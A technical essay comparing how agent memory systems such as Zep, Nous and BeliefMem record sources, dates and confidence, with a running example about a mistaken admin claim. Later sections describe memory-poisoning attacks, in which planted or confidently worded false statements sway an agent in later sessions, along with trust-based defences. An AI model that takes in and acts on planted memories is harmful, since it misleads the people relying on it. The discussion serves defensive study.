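Zep is a commercial agent memory built on Graphiti, the company's open-source software for turning text into a graph. Zep (2026) explains the design with a medical example in which an agent queries its memory about a patient and gets back "Patient has a penicillin allergy." The memory built this sentence from an export from the electronic health record, a lab report, and something the patient typed into an intake chat. The sentence doesn't show whether a clinician recorded the allergy or the patient mentioned it in passing, which a doctor would want to know.

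Zep's graph has three kinds of item:

- **Episodes** are the raw sources, such as a chat message or a piece of a document. Zep keeps them exactly as they arrived.
- **Entities** are the people and things that a language model finds in the episodes, here the patient and penicillin.
- **Facts** are dated statements about how two entities are related. The allergy is a fact on the edge, or connecting line, between the patient and penicillin.

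As Zep builds the graph, it also links each fact to the episodes behind it. A program can follow these links from the allergy to the three documents, or start from one document and find every fact that came from it. In the admin case, "Alice is an admin" would link to Dana's message and to any email from the personnel office. The links serve some of the functions of justifications in a truth maintenance system.

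In the talk *Citation Needed*, Zep's founder, Chalef (2026), argues that a program has to record the links between facts and their sources when the model writes the facts. The model puts facts in its own words, so searching for the same sentence later won't reliably find the source.

### Why one source identifier isn't enough

A simpler design would give each fact a single field that names its source. This works in a data warehouse, where a program copies each value from one known place. Zep describes three ways in which extraction by a language model breaks it:

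- **A fact can have several sources.** If the field for "Alice is an admin" names only Dana, her correction of 20 May removes a fact that the personnel email still supports.
- **Entities merge.** When the memory works out that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, the merged entity needs the links from both. If it keeps only one set, some facts lose their way back to their sources.
- **New information replaces old facts.** The memory then has to record which episode ended the old fact, and a field for where the fact came from has no room for that.

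Merging entities is risky because it can repeat Dana's mistake of confusing two people called Alice. According to Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, the software keeps two entities separate when it isn't sure they are the same, because a wrong merge is hard to undo. A search will often find both anyway.

The list of episodes, however, mixes evidence for a fact with evidence against it. According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, it includes the episode that first stated the fact, any that repeated it, and any that invalidated it. The directory report that ended Alice's role would therefore be on the same list as Dana's remark, and a program that measured support by counting entries would wrongly include the report.

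### When a fact was true and when the memory learned it

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the time when something happened from the time when a memory recorded it. Zep's *Facts* lists four dates for each fact, two on each time line. Suppose the staff directory reports on 12 June that the company revoked Alice's role on 8 June:

| Field | What it records | Alice's role |
|---|---|---|
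| valid_at | When the fact became true | 3 May |
| created_at | When Zep stored it | 3 May |
| invalid_at | When it stopped being true | 8 June |
| expired_at | When Zep marked it as invalid | 12 June |

The agent gave Alice access to the customer database on 10 June. A reviewer can see from these dates that she was no longer an admin that day and that the agent's memory didn't yet contain the change. The fix is to get directory updates to the agent sooner. If the memory held only the latest value and the revocation date, the agent would seem to have ignored something it knew.

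Zep infers the first and third dates from the text, and uses the message's date if the text gives no other. If a message written on 15 May 2025 said "Bob works at Acme", Zep would record that day as the start of his job, even if he had worked there for years. Likewise, the 3 May date for Alice's role is only the day Dana spoke.

The dates record changes better than mistakes. Dana says on 20 May that she had the wrong Alice, so the claim about this Alice was never true. None of the four fields is meant for that case, and an end date of 20 May would wrongly imply that Alice was an admin for 17 days. Wikidata marks claims that have stopped being true differently from claims that never were.

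Zep also resolves conflicts by time, invalidating an old fact when a new one contradicts it. In its example, Kendra loves Adidas shoes until hers break, and then says she prefers Puma. Kendra is the best authority on what she likes, so her latest statement should count. But the same rule would let Alice's own word override the directory. This bias toward the latest speaker is also a problem in belief revision theory. The *Facts* page warns that its date fields don't establish that a fact is true.

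### Any source or every source

Developers can tag an episode when they add it, for example as verified, and the facts that come from it inherit the tag. Suppose a fact has three episodes behind it, two of them verified. Whether to treat the fact as verified depends, Chalef argues, on which mistake would be worse:

| Fact | Worse mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | Missing a real allergy | Block the prescription if any source reports the allergy |
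| The patient's consent is on file | Operating without consent | Go ahead only if every source is verified |

If the memory keeps its sources, each application can set its own standard of evidence. This is a strong argument for keeping them, because storing only a single verdict on whether the patient "has an allergy" would impose one standard on every use. Dana's remark could be enough evidence to copy Alice on an email about admin training but not enough to open the database.

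However, under the rule for consent, a fact can fail the test because new support for it arrives. Suppose the hospital has a verified consent form, and the patient later mentions in an unverified chat that she signed it. The fact now has an unverified source, so it fails, although the evidence for it is at least as good as before.

Requiring every source to be reliable makes sense when the conclusion requires all of them. Suppose Dana writes that Alice is the new platform lead, and Carl writes that the platform lead is always an admin. The conclusion that Alice is an admin depends on both messages, so a mistake in either would undermine it. If Dana and Carl had each said independently that Alice was an admin, one reliable message would be enough. Zep's list looks the same in both cases, whereas a truth maintenance system would record one justification in the first and two in the second.

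Zep's search can't apply the rule for consent directly either. According to the company's blog post, developers can combine conditions with AND and OR, but a fact matches the filter if any one of its episodes does. AND only requires that the same episode meet all the conditions. To check every source, an application has to go through the fact's list of episodes itself.

The fact's combined tags can't reliably show whether every source was verified. Zep's *Episode metadata on derived objects* announces that applications can now retrieve these tags, but Zep merges them into a list of distinct values. Two verified episodes and a third with no tag would produce the single value "true", the same result as three verified episodes.

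### Deleting a source

If the hospital has to delete the intake chat, perhaps because the patient asks, it also has to decide what to do with the facts that came from the chat. Under Zep's rule, the hospital deletes a fact only when no remaining episode supports it. The allergy stays because the health record and the lab report still support it, but "Patient prefers contact by chat" is deleted because the chat was its only source.

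Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph* describes two limits. Zep keeps a short summary of each entity and doesn't rewrite it after a deletion, so the patient's summary may still mention the preference. And if the deleted episode had invalidated a fact, that fact stays invalidated. If somebody deleted the directory report of 12 June because it turned out to be about the other Alice, Zep would still mark Alice's role as ended, whereas Doyle's system would restore it.

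Zep also counts episodes that invalidated a fact as associated with it, so "Alice is an admin" could remain after Dana's remark was deleted with only a denial attached, though it would be marked as invalid. The rule works only if each remaining source is enough by itself. If the agent worked out Alice's role from Dana's and Carl's messages together and somebody deleted Carl's, the fact would stay despite losing half its support.

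The behaviour also differs between versions and interfaces. An earlier edition of Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph* said that deleting an episode removed every fact associated with it, even facts with other support. According to the documentation of Gralkor, a package that uses Graphiti, Graphiti's own function deletes the facts that the episode created. If Dana's message came first, deleting it could therefore remove Alice's role even though the personnel email also supports it. In *Erasing What Was Extracted*, the developer mdproctor found that deleting an episode through Graphiti's web interface left all the derived facts in place. It is worth testing the rule on a given installation before relying on it.

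### What the model gets to read

Zep's standard text for the prompt gives each fact with its dates, such as "Alice is an admin (3 May - present)", but not who reported it. Zep's *Searching the Graph* recommends a search that combines facts with several kinds of summary but leaves out the original episodes. Developers can search the episodes separately or design their own text for the prompt, but by default the model reads a belief entry with dates.

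The extracted fact may already have lost its hedge, as most of the rumours did in Kwon's test of Zep. The original message would still be in the store, but nothing in the prompt would give the model a reason to look it up. The word "present" could mislead the model further, since on 10 June it means only that nobody has contradicted Dana. Zep sensibly tells developers to pass the text to the model as untrusted data because it can contain other people's words, but that advice applies equally to a rumour and a directory listing.

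Zep's design also relies heavily on language models. Chalef calls building the graph "really expensive", and the company says it has cut that cost by 40% in six months. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, cite a measurement of more than 600,000 tokens to store a single LoCoMo conversation. The measurement comes from Mem0, a competitor of Zep, although Zhu and Wu call the evaluation independent. They are also building a rival product.

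### Eywa's check before storing a belief

Eywa follows a principle that its developer calls "evidence before belief". It stores a message in four steps:

1. It saves the user's message unchanged, with the time and the speaker's role.
2. A program without a language model lists the dates, sums of money, web addresses and similar details in the message.
3. A language model proposes facts.
4. Another check compares each proposed fact with the saved message. Eywa stores the ones that pass, with a link to the message.

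The last step applies four tests. The fact must share enough wording with the source. Exact values, such as dates, must match. The person it is about must appear in the source or already be known to the system. The fact must also keep any denial or expression of doubt in the source. "Alice is an admin" should fail the fourth test because Dana said "I think", if the program recognizes the phrase as a hedge. Kwon's word lists missed many hedges, and *Eywa* doesn't give a figure for its own detector.

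In an audit, the check rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because they shared too little wording with the source or contained invented values. About two-thirds of them had no exact value to compare, so the check had to rely on its other tests for those. Shared wording is a weak test of meaning because sentences that mean different things, such as "Alice promoted Dana" and "Dana promoted Alice", can contain exactly the same words.

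In the paper's words, "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." If Dana is mistaken or sarcastic, Eywa can store what she said with a perfect link to her message, and the resulting fact will still be false. Some other part of the agent has to decide whether to believe her.

Eywa's default search also returns short facts without the original messages, although it adds excerpts for some questions, such as those asking for a list or an exact detail. Saved traces help most with finding out why an answer was wrong. A developer couldn't tell from the final score alone which part to repair. Of the 59 questions that Eywa failed on LongMemEval-S, 27 failed because the search missed the fact and 12 because the extractor had never recorded it. Only one failed because the answering model had the evidence it needed but didn't use it.

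### Hindsight's "objective facts"

Hindsight divides memory by the kind of statement an entry makes. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe four "networks", with an example of each:

| Network | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World | "Objective facts" about the outside world | Alice works at Google in Mountain View on the AI team |
| Experience | What the agent itself did, in the first person | I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice for hiking |
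| Opinion | The agent's own judgments, each with a confidence score | Python is better for data science (0.85) |
| Observation | Summaries of a person or thing, drawn from other entries | Alice is a software engineer at Google specializing in machine learning |

Under this division, if the agent tells Mira on 12 May that Alice is an admin, that statement belongs under experience as something the agent said. The agent is then less likely to mistake it for a new report about Alice.

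The label "objective facts" is harder to defend. An agent usually learns where Alice works because she or somebody else mentions it. If Alice said so, the agent has observed only her statement, and she might have exaggerated her job or left Google since. Hindsight's extraction prompt includes a similar example, in which a user says, "My roommate Emily got married. She works at Google." The correct output, according to the prompt, is that Emily, the user's roommate, got married and works at Google. This presents what the user said as fact, without recording that anyone reported it.

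The output format has fields for what happened, when, where, why and who was involved, but none for who said it. The text of an entry can still name the speaker, because Hindsight instructs the model to write detailed accounts of whole exchanges. In one example, Alice and Bob choose a name for a playlist, and the entry records who suggested what. But nothing requires the model to name the speaker, and it could just as well write that Alice is an admin without recording who said so.

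Only opinions have a confidence score. The score rises by a fixed step when new evidence supports the opinion, falls by one step when evidence weakens it and falls by two when evidence contradicts it. The agent can therefore record doubt about whether Python is best for data science, but not about Dana's claim that Alice may open the customer database, because that is a claim about the world. Doubt would be more useful there, since the agent can't see for itself whether Dana is right.

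The prompt for observations makes it even harder to keep a hedge. It instructs the model to focus on what "we KNOW" and lists "John probably likes his job" among the sentences to avoid. This is meant to stop the model from speculating, but if the entry being summarized is Dana's guess, a model that follows the instruction must omit the guess or state it as fact.

### MEMIR's rule that every fact needs a quotation

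MEMIR's design starts from psychologists' work on source monitoring. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, divide a memory into small pieces with different roles. Spans are exact quotations from the conversation. Cues are names, times and events that help with searching. Claims are statements that the system may treat as facts.

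If S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans behind a cue or claim x, then the rule is

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S.

Every cue and every claim must have at least one supporting quotation. Only claims count as facts. If a search finds a quotation or a name, the system follows its links to claims, and discards the result if it has no linked claims. The answering model receives each selected claim with its quotations and dates, and has instructions to say so if they aren't enough to answer the question.

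For Dana's remark, the claim might be "Alice was promoted to admin" and the quotation "I think Alice was promoted to admin." The model's prompt on 10 June would include both. This is better than Zep's default text because the quotation keeps Dana's "I think", which the claim omits.

But in many cases MEMIR does remove the hedge or the speaker from the claim itself. Its prompt tells the writing model to avoid sentences built around words like "said" and to "Write the underlying fact instead." The rule then treats that sentence as a fact because it has a quotation, although a lie can be quoted too. The same model writes the claim and chooses its quotations, so the rule doesn't independently test whether the quoted words support the claim. Eywa's comparison of wording is crude, but it would catch some of these errors.

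Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 400 questions about 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each. MEMIR scored 48.26 out of 100, ahead of the next best system, SimpleMem, at 40.68. On questions about contradictions, MEMIR scored 32.3 and SimpleMem 20.6. On questions that the conversation didn't answer, MEMIR scored 37.5, and the best of the other systems scored 25.0. Links to quotations might well help with both kinds of question, but the scores are still low. MEMIR's score on contradictions fell to 21.2 with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, so its performance depends heavily on how well the model reads the evidence.

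Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Part removed | What the system did without it |
|---|---|
| Claims | It answered from quotations and the surrounding conversation |
| Cues | It kept claims and quotations but lost the separate names, times and events |
| The route through claims | It let search results reach the model with no claim attached |
| Grouping | It gave the model claims, quotations and cues in one flat list |

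They conclude that keeping these roles separate makes the memory more reliable. None of the four tests removes only the links between claims and quotations. The test without grouping comes closest to measuring the value of those links, because the model no longer sees which quotation belongs to which claim, but it also breaks up the cues and the record of how the search found each item.

### Whether source links improve the answers

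None of the results for these four systems isolates the benefit of source links. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes another memory for personal agents, notes that Zep's evaluation emphasizes conversational benchmarks. *Eywa* lists among its limitations the lack of any significance tests and of a full set of tests with parts of the system removed. Latimer and colleagues report that a 20-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on LongMemEval with Hindsight, compared with 39.0% when the whole history was in the prompt, but Hindsight changed the extraction, the search and the summaries at once.

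Zhu and Wu have a stricter citation rule, which lets an answer cite only evidence the model has opened. They write that this makes fabrication structurally impossible. The rule prevents citations to documents the model never saw, but a model can open Dana's message, cite it correctly and still misreport it. Their experiments compare search methods and language models, and don't test the citation rule.

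Comparisons between products can't fill the gap. Zep's score on LoCoMo is 59.2% in *Eywa* and 75.1% in *Hindsight is 20/20*, and both papers took the figure from other companies' results. That 16-point difference is larger than many of those between competing systems. *Hindsight is 20/20* also took most of its LongMemEval comparisons from a competitor's report, in which a different model had graded the answers. Scores also depend on the model that writes the memory. In *Eywa*, one answering model's score rose from 69.1% to 79.7% when a stronger model had written the memory, although the design was the same.

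TriMem and Tether provide better evidence. TriMem gave better answers when its links led the model to the original dialogue, and Tether's links revealed conclusions that had lost their support. In both cases, the links affected what the model saw before it answered, whereas Zep's and Eywa's default searches mostly don't return the source.

A direct test would give two agents the same facts and remove the links from one agent's memory. A source would then withdraw a remark or turn out to be unreliable. The experimenters would count how many affected facts each agent found and how many sound ones it discarded. LoCoMo can't provide this test because, as *Eywa* points out, it has no separate category for revised information. *Eywa* calls for a new benchmark built around updates and replaced facts.

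## Nous: storing a probability instead of a sentence

The links in Zep, Eywa and MEMIR connect a claim to its evidence, but they don't show how likely the claim is to be true. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory that stores that probability. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as Alice's role, Nous holds a probability for every possible value and recalculates them when a report arrives.

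This is the strongest case for storing beliefs. An entry such as "admin 0.14, viewer 0.86" fits on one line, records the uncertainty that a bare claim omits, and saves the model from reweighing every report for each request. The agent can also set its own thresholds, perhaps 0.6 for copying Alice on an email and 0.99 for opening the customer database.

### How one report changes the belief

Suppose Alice's role has two possible values, and the memory gives viewer a probability of 0.9 and admin 0.1. Dana then says that Alice is an admin. Nous first measures how surprising the report is:

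S = −log₂ p(reported value).

Here S is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. A report that Alice is a viewer would score only 0.15 bits, because the memory already gave that a probability of about 0.9.

Nous then applies Bayes' rule:

new p(v) = L(v) p(v) / Σ L(u) p(u),

where the sum covers every possible value u, and L(v) is the probability of getting this report if v is the true value. If the report has reliability r and there are n possible values, L is r for the reported value and (1 − r)/(n − 1) for each of the others. With r = 0.99, the new probability that Alice is an admin is

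0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92.

The result depends heavily on r:

| Reliability given to Dana's report | Probability that Alice is an admin |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 0.03 |

Every row has the same remark and starting belief, so the updated belief is only as accurate as the reliability assigned to the source.

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. With two possible values, a reliability below 0.5 makes a report count as evidence against what it claims. Nous later gave hedged statements an average reliability of 0.23, so Dana's "I think Alice was promoted" would make the agent surer that Alice was *not* an admin. The formula treats an unsure speaker as someone who is usually wrong, but that speaker may just be guessing, with no information either way. A designer could fix this by keeping r at or above 1/n, where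 a report changes nothing.

When no reports arrive, Nous lets the belief fade by moving all the probabilities towards equality:

p after time t = λᵗ p(v) + (1 − λᵗ)/n,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed. If λ is 0.98 per day, a probability of 0.92 on 3 May falls to 0.69 by 10 June, which seems reasonable for a remark that may be out of date. But if nobody had mentioned Alice at all, her 0.1 chance of being an admin would rise to 0.31 over the same 38 days. It would be safer for the belief to fade towards the share of employees who are admins. Singh's tests on LoCoMo never triggered this rule, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

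Nous also logs each change. The log entry, called a delta, contains the person, the attribute, the probabilities before and after, the surprise, the time and the supporting text, but has no field for the source.

### No gain until reports differ in reliability

To test whether Bayes' rule helps, Singh replaced it with a rule that keeps only the latest value. On 385 questions from three LoCoMo conversations, the latest-value rule scored 72.5 and the full version of Nous scored 69.6 when a language model graded the answers. For word overlap with the reference answers, the scores were 36.3 and 36.8. Nous's ability to list every value it has recorded for an attribute mattered more. The list helps with questions such as what somebody has painted over the years, and removing it lowered the model-graded score from 69.6 to 66.6.

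According to Singh, there was no gain because LoCoMo's speakers seldom contradict each other and the extraction step gave every statement the same reliability. Bayes' rule then can't weight a careful source above a careless one, so the result mostly follows recent or frequent values. Bhowmik (2026) found the same limit while testing defences for agent memory in *The Price of Safety*. LoCoMo doesn't record where a message came from, so a check that blocks everything except the user's own messages never blocked any. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test whether trusting some sources more than others helps.

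Singh next had a language model estimate the reliability of each claim from its wording. Words like "maybe" lowered the estimate, and words like "confirmed" raised it. The test used 60 invented scenarios in which people make statements, some of them false, about something that may change, and the system has to give its current value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | Nous | Latest value | Most frequent value | Model reading every statement |
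|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, with false reports | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of these four | 100 | 67 | 46 | 90 |
| Confident falsehoods and hedged truths | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

Nous's advantage over the latest-value rule is large, and it appears exactly where reports conflict. Its lead over the model that read every statement is less secure. The percentages are consistent with 12 scenarios of each kind, and if that is the number, the ten-point gap comes from five scenarios out of 48. Singh also wrote four of the five kinds so that confident statements tended to be true. That link between confidence and truth may hold for much ordinary talk, but Singh assumed it and didn't test it. The link also hides the flaw in the formula, because when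 hedged statements are mostly false, counting them as evidence against their own claims does no harm.

### The same answers with two scores

Singh graded Nous's answers to all 1,540 LoCoMo questions in two ways. Scoring by word overlap gave an average of 32.5 out of 100 across four types of question. Scoring with a language model, which counted any wording with the right key facts as correct, gave 60.0. Both methods graded the same answers, so the 27.5-point difference comes entirely from the grading.

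Word overlap penalises correct answers that use different words, while a grading model can accept wrong ones. In its audit of LoCoMo, penfieldlabs wrote a wrong answer on the right topic for every question, and the usual grading model accepted 63% of them. The model caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted most of the vague answers. Nous's two scores differed most on questions that also need general knowledge, where it scored 10.5 by word overlap and 62.5 by model. On those questions, Nous had retrieved fewer than half the words in the reference answers.

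Singh's comparison of Nous with A-MEM, another agent memory, needs similar care. Singh reports a 39-point lead for Nous on questions about time, with word-overlap scores of 51.1 for Nous and 12.1 for A-MEM. But *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same four A-MEM scores under different headings, with 12.1 for general-knowledge questions and 45.9 for questions about time. If those headings are right, Nous leads by only about five points.

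### BeliefMem keeps several conclusions

Liao and colleagues designed BeliefMem to stop an agent from settling on a conclusion too early. In their example, an online service fails to respond several times. An ordinary memory records that the service has failed, so the agent stops using it and never learns that it was only busy. BeliefMem stores both explanations, each with a score, and the agent sees both when it next considers using the service.

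A language model estimates how strongly each new observation supports a conclusion. If p is the current score and s is the strength of the new evidence, then

new p = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − s), 0.99).

This is called a Noisy-OR rule. It treats 1 − p as the remaining doubt, and each supporting report removes a share of that doubt. Unlike the probabilities in Nous, the scores of rival conclusions are separate and needn't add up to 1. Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities, so conclusions that score 0.9 may be true much less often than nine times out of ten.

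BeliefMem's settings let it record little of Dana's doubt. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9, so even if the model rated her guess at 0.4, BeliefMem would store "admin" at 0.7. If Carl then said the same thing with a strength of 0.7, the score would rise to 0.91. When a report supports a rival conclusion, the old one falls to 0.25, whoever made the report. If Mira said that Alice was a viewer, "viewer" would enter at 0.7 or more and immediately lead. Another such remark from Carl would put "admin" ahead again. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memories for flipping this way. BeliefMem's advantage is that it still shows the model both conclusions, archives the earlier scores and keeps references to the messages behind them.

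They tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, using word overlap, and on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks:

| Version | LoCoMo score | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All conclusions with scores | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| All conclusions, scores hidden | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |

This need not contradict Singh's finding that probabilities added nothing on LoCoMo. The version with one conclusion per attribute would remember only one of a person's hobbies, for instance, and Singh also found that losing such lists lowered scores. That version is also a poor substitute for an ordinary memory. It scored 22.6, while Mem0 scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark. The ALFWorld result is better evidence that storing alternatives is useful, because an agent that fails at one action can try another. Liao and colleagues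 also tested how well memories recover from errors, by picking out 102 seriously wrong entries and supplying a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many entries as a memory with single conclusions.

### When the speaker wants to be believed

Nous and BeliefMem both have a language model judge a report from its text, which the speaker controls. Singh wrote a false statement in a confident, official style, and Nous's estimator gave it an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for a hedged version. Since Singh wrote both the statement and the estimator, this shows the weakness exists but not how often an attack would succeed against a product in use. In Kwon's experiments, models reading memory entries showed a similar weakness, responding more to confident wording than to a named source.

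This matters because of memory poisoning, where someone plants a false statement in an agent's memory to affect later sessions. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reports that security specialists think it could be worse than prompt injection. Prompt injection tricks an assistant during a conversation and usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a planted memory can affect the agent weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

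TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, the type of source, a risk score and whether a user has confirmed it. Each entry would be close to a record of testimony. If a new entry contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user confirmed it.

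Screening the text alone does little to stop plain false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 of them to a memory, about 1.2% of its contents, and accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter that was good at detecting hidden instructions blocked none of the 360. A filter can recognise an instruction to the model by its wording, but it can't tell from the wording whether "Alice is an admin" is true.

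### Capping trust by source

Singh's solution is to use the lower of two numbers:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording).

Hedging can lower the reliability assigned to a report, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for its source. In a simulation, four trusted reports established the true value before up to 50 false ones arrived from a source with a trust level of 0.2. The false value never replaced the true one. With 50 false reports, it always did so in memories that followed the latest value, the majority or the wording alone. It also did so when Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, so the protection comes from knowing the source, not from Bayes' rule.

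The result follows from the formula. At a trust level of 0.2, each false report counts as evidence for the true value, so additional false reports make the agent more certain of it. At 0.5, they have no effect. Above that, each report adds a little support for the false value, and enough of them will outweigh any fixed number of trusted ones. Singh found that the defence failed above about 0.55.

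The cap also blocks true reports. When Singh sent correct information through a source with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most noise. In Alice's case, a true report at that level would lower the probability that she is an admin from 0.10 to 0.05. Keeping r at or above 0.5 would prevent true reports from making the agent less confident in the truth, but the agent would still ignore them.

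Karunanidhi found the same trade-off in a memory that ranks search results partly by trust in their source. With the default setting, the ranking made no detectable difference to the damage from false statements. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources and no false statements had been planted, that setting reduced accuracy from 86% to 4%, because none of the evidence reached the model. Karunanidhi suggests an untested remedy, which is to limit how much of the prompt untrusted sources can fill while still including some of their material.

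Singh also supplied the trust levels by hand, and they are useful only if the memory tracks where a claim began. When a trusted tool passed on a false claim from an untrusted source, and the memory assigned the claim the tool's trust level, the false value won every time. Tracing the claim to its origin restored the protection, but Singh only simulated the tracing. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) makes the same point about an agent's own summaries, which can hide that their content came from an untrusted web page. The agent's note of 12 May, "Alice's admin status confirmed", hides Dana's guess in the same way, and the guess would gain weight if the memory assigned more trust to the agent's notes than to Dana's statements.

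Other defences also combine source and content. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gives every entry a trust score based on its content and on extra checks, such as comparing an answer with a known correct one, and lowers the score as the entry ages. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time without a provenance score and never with it. But that score also penalises text that reads like an instruction, so the result may not extend to a plain false statement about Alice.

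Checking a memory is also harder without its source. Bhowmik had a language model screen retrieved memories for suspicious entries, using conversations that contained no attacks. The model was given only the short extracted text, not the original message, and it withheld at least one entry on 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 sampled removals found a reason in the content for only 2, so the model was removing sound entries without good grounds, though accuracy didn't measurably fall.

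### Learning reliability from past answers

An agent can check how often a source has been right instead of judging its wording. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) does this for a language model that consults six other models. Each adviser starts with a reliability estimate of one half. When the correct answer to a question becomes known, the memory updates each adviser's estimate for similar questions, so it can trust one adviser on science and another on language. It also estimates how well the main model would do alone, and skips the advice when working alone seems better.

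On a set of harder tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone. When Feng and colleagues replaced the advisers' answers with misleading ones, it scored 50.6% if it always read them and 68.6% with BaRe-Mem. It took advice on 21% of questions, down from 90% with normal advice. The method requires somebody to find out which answers were right.

To estimate Dana's reliability, the agent could compare her earlier remarks about promotions with the staff directory. If eight out of ten were correct, a common method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 9/12, or 0.75. Her new remark would then raise the probability that Alice is an admin from 0.10 to 0.25. But the agent can make this comparison only if it has kept her earlier remarks under her name. A good record also doesn't protect against a source that starts to lie.

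### Taking a discredited report back out

Suppose Dana's report that Alice is an admin has a reliability of 0.99, and Mira, with a reliability of 0.6, says the same. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of admin divided by the probability of viewer. With two possible values, a report of admin with reliability r multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). The odds start at 1/9. Dana's report multiplies them by 99 and Mira's by 1.5, giving odds of 16.5, or a probability of 0.94.

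Twelve separate reports with a reliability of 0.6 would also give 0.94. If Dana withdraws her remark on 20 May, the right correction depends on which of these happened:

| How the memory reached 0.94 | Probability without Dana's report |
|---|---|
| Dana at 0.99 and Mira at 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Dana and eleven others, all at 0.6 | 0.91 |

The stored probability is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to refuse Alice's request. The ranks in Boutilier and colleagues' version of belief revision have the same problem.

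Nous's log partly solves this. Each delta has the probabilities before and after a report, so a program can calculate how much the report multiplied the odds and divide by the same amount. But it first has to find Dana's reports, and without a source field it can do that only if the supporting text names her. If the belief has faded between reports, dividing no longer gives the exact answer, and the program has to recalculate from the beginning without her reports. A log that made this easy would list each speaker, statement, date and reliability, so it would be a set of testimony records, with the probability as a belief derived from them.

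Philosophers have found a related problem with updating a probability directly on a claim. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, imagines someone who sees what looks like a red jellybean and then notices that the lights have a red tint. Her confidence that the jellybean is red should return to its starting point. But if she responded to the first look by raising the probability that it is red, the usual Bayesian rules don't let the discovery about the lights lower it again. Brian Miller explains that if two propositions are independent, updating on one can't create a negative connection between them. The colour of the lights was irrelevant to the jellybean's colour before she looked, so the rules still treat it as irrelevant afterwards.

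The same thing can happen with Dana's remark. Whether she confuses people had no bearing on Alice's role until she spoke. If the memory responds to her remark only by raising the probability of "admin" to 0.92, that probability stays at 0.92 even after the agent learns that she mixed up two people.

Weisberg concludes that these rules can't properly take account of background beliefs. Miller replies that the rules are only part of the Bayesian account of learning from experience, and that the other part doesn't have to keep the two propositions independent. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and that with a suitable set, later discoveries can undermine the earlier evidence.

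For an agent, a suitable set would combine Alice's role with whether Dana had the right person in mind. Suppose that one in twenty of Dana's remarks is about the wrong person and provides no evidence about this Alice, and that the rest are 99% reliable. Her report then raises the probability of "admin" from 0.10 to 0.76, and her admission of 20 May returns it to 0.10. This works because the memory treats "Dana said so" as the evidence and keeps a separate possibility that the remark was about the wrong person, much like the extra assumption in de Kleer's system. The agent can't add that possibility on 20 May if it kept only the number 0.92 from 3 May.

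## Shared memory: one report that comes back as several

When several agents share one memory, an entry becomes testimony for the next agent that reads it, and that agent may save its own rewording. Suppose the helpdesk agent writes "Alice is an admin" because Dana said so. The payroll agent reads this and writes "Alice holds the admin role." The onboarding agent reads both entries and writes "Alice has admin access." When the agent that guards the customer database searches the memory, it finds matching entries from three agents, although all three come from Dana's report.

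Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, call this a false majority. It can grow, because an agent that accepts the claim stores its own conclusion as further evidence. Searching by similarity makes this worse, since it tends to return entries that share a source and miss the independent report that would settle the matter.

### How 4 to 1 becomes 64 to 1

Suppose Dana is right 80% of the time, and Alice was as likely as not to be an admin before Dana spoke. By Bayes' rule, Dana's report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If the database agent treats the three entries as independent reports, each as reliable as Dana, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

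4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.98. The chance of a mistake seems to have dropped from one in five to one in 65, but nobody has learned anything new about Alice.

If each entry records Dana's message of 3 May as its origin, the agent can see that there is only one report and keep the odds at 4 to 1. If the memory stores only beliefs, the agent can't tell, because the same three sentences would be there if Dana, Carl and the personnel office had each checked Alice's role separately. In that case, 64 to 1 would be correct.

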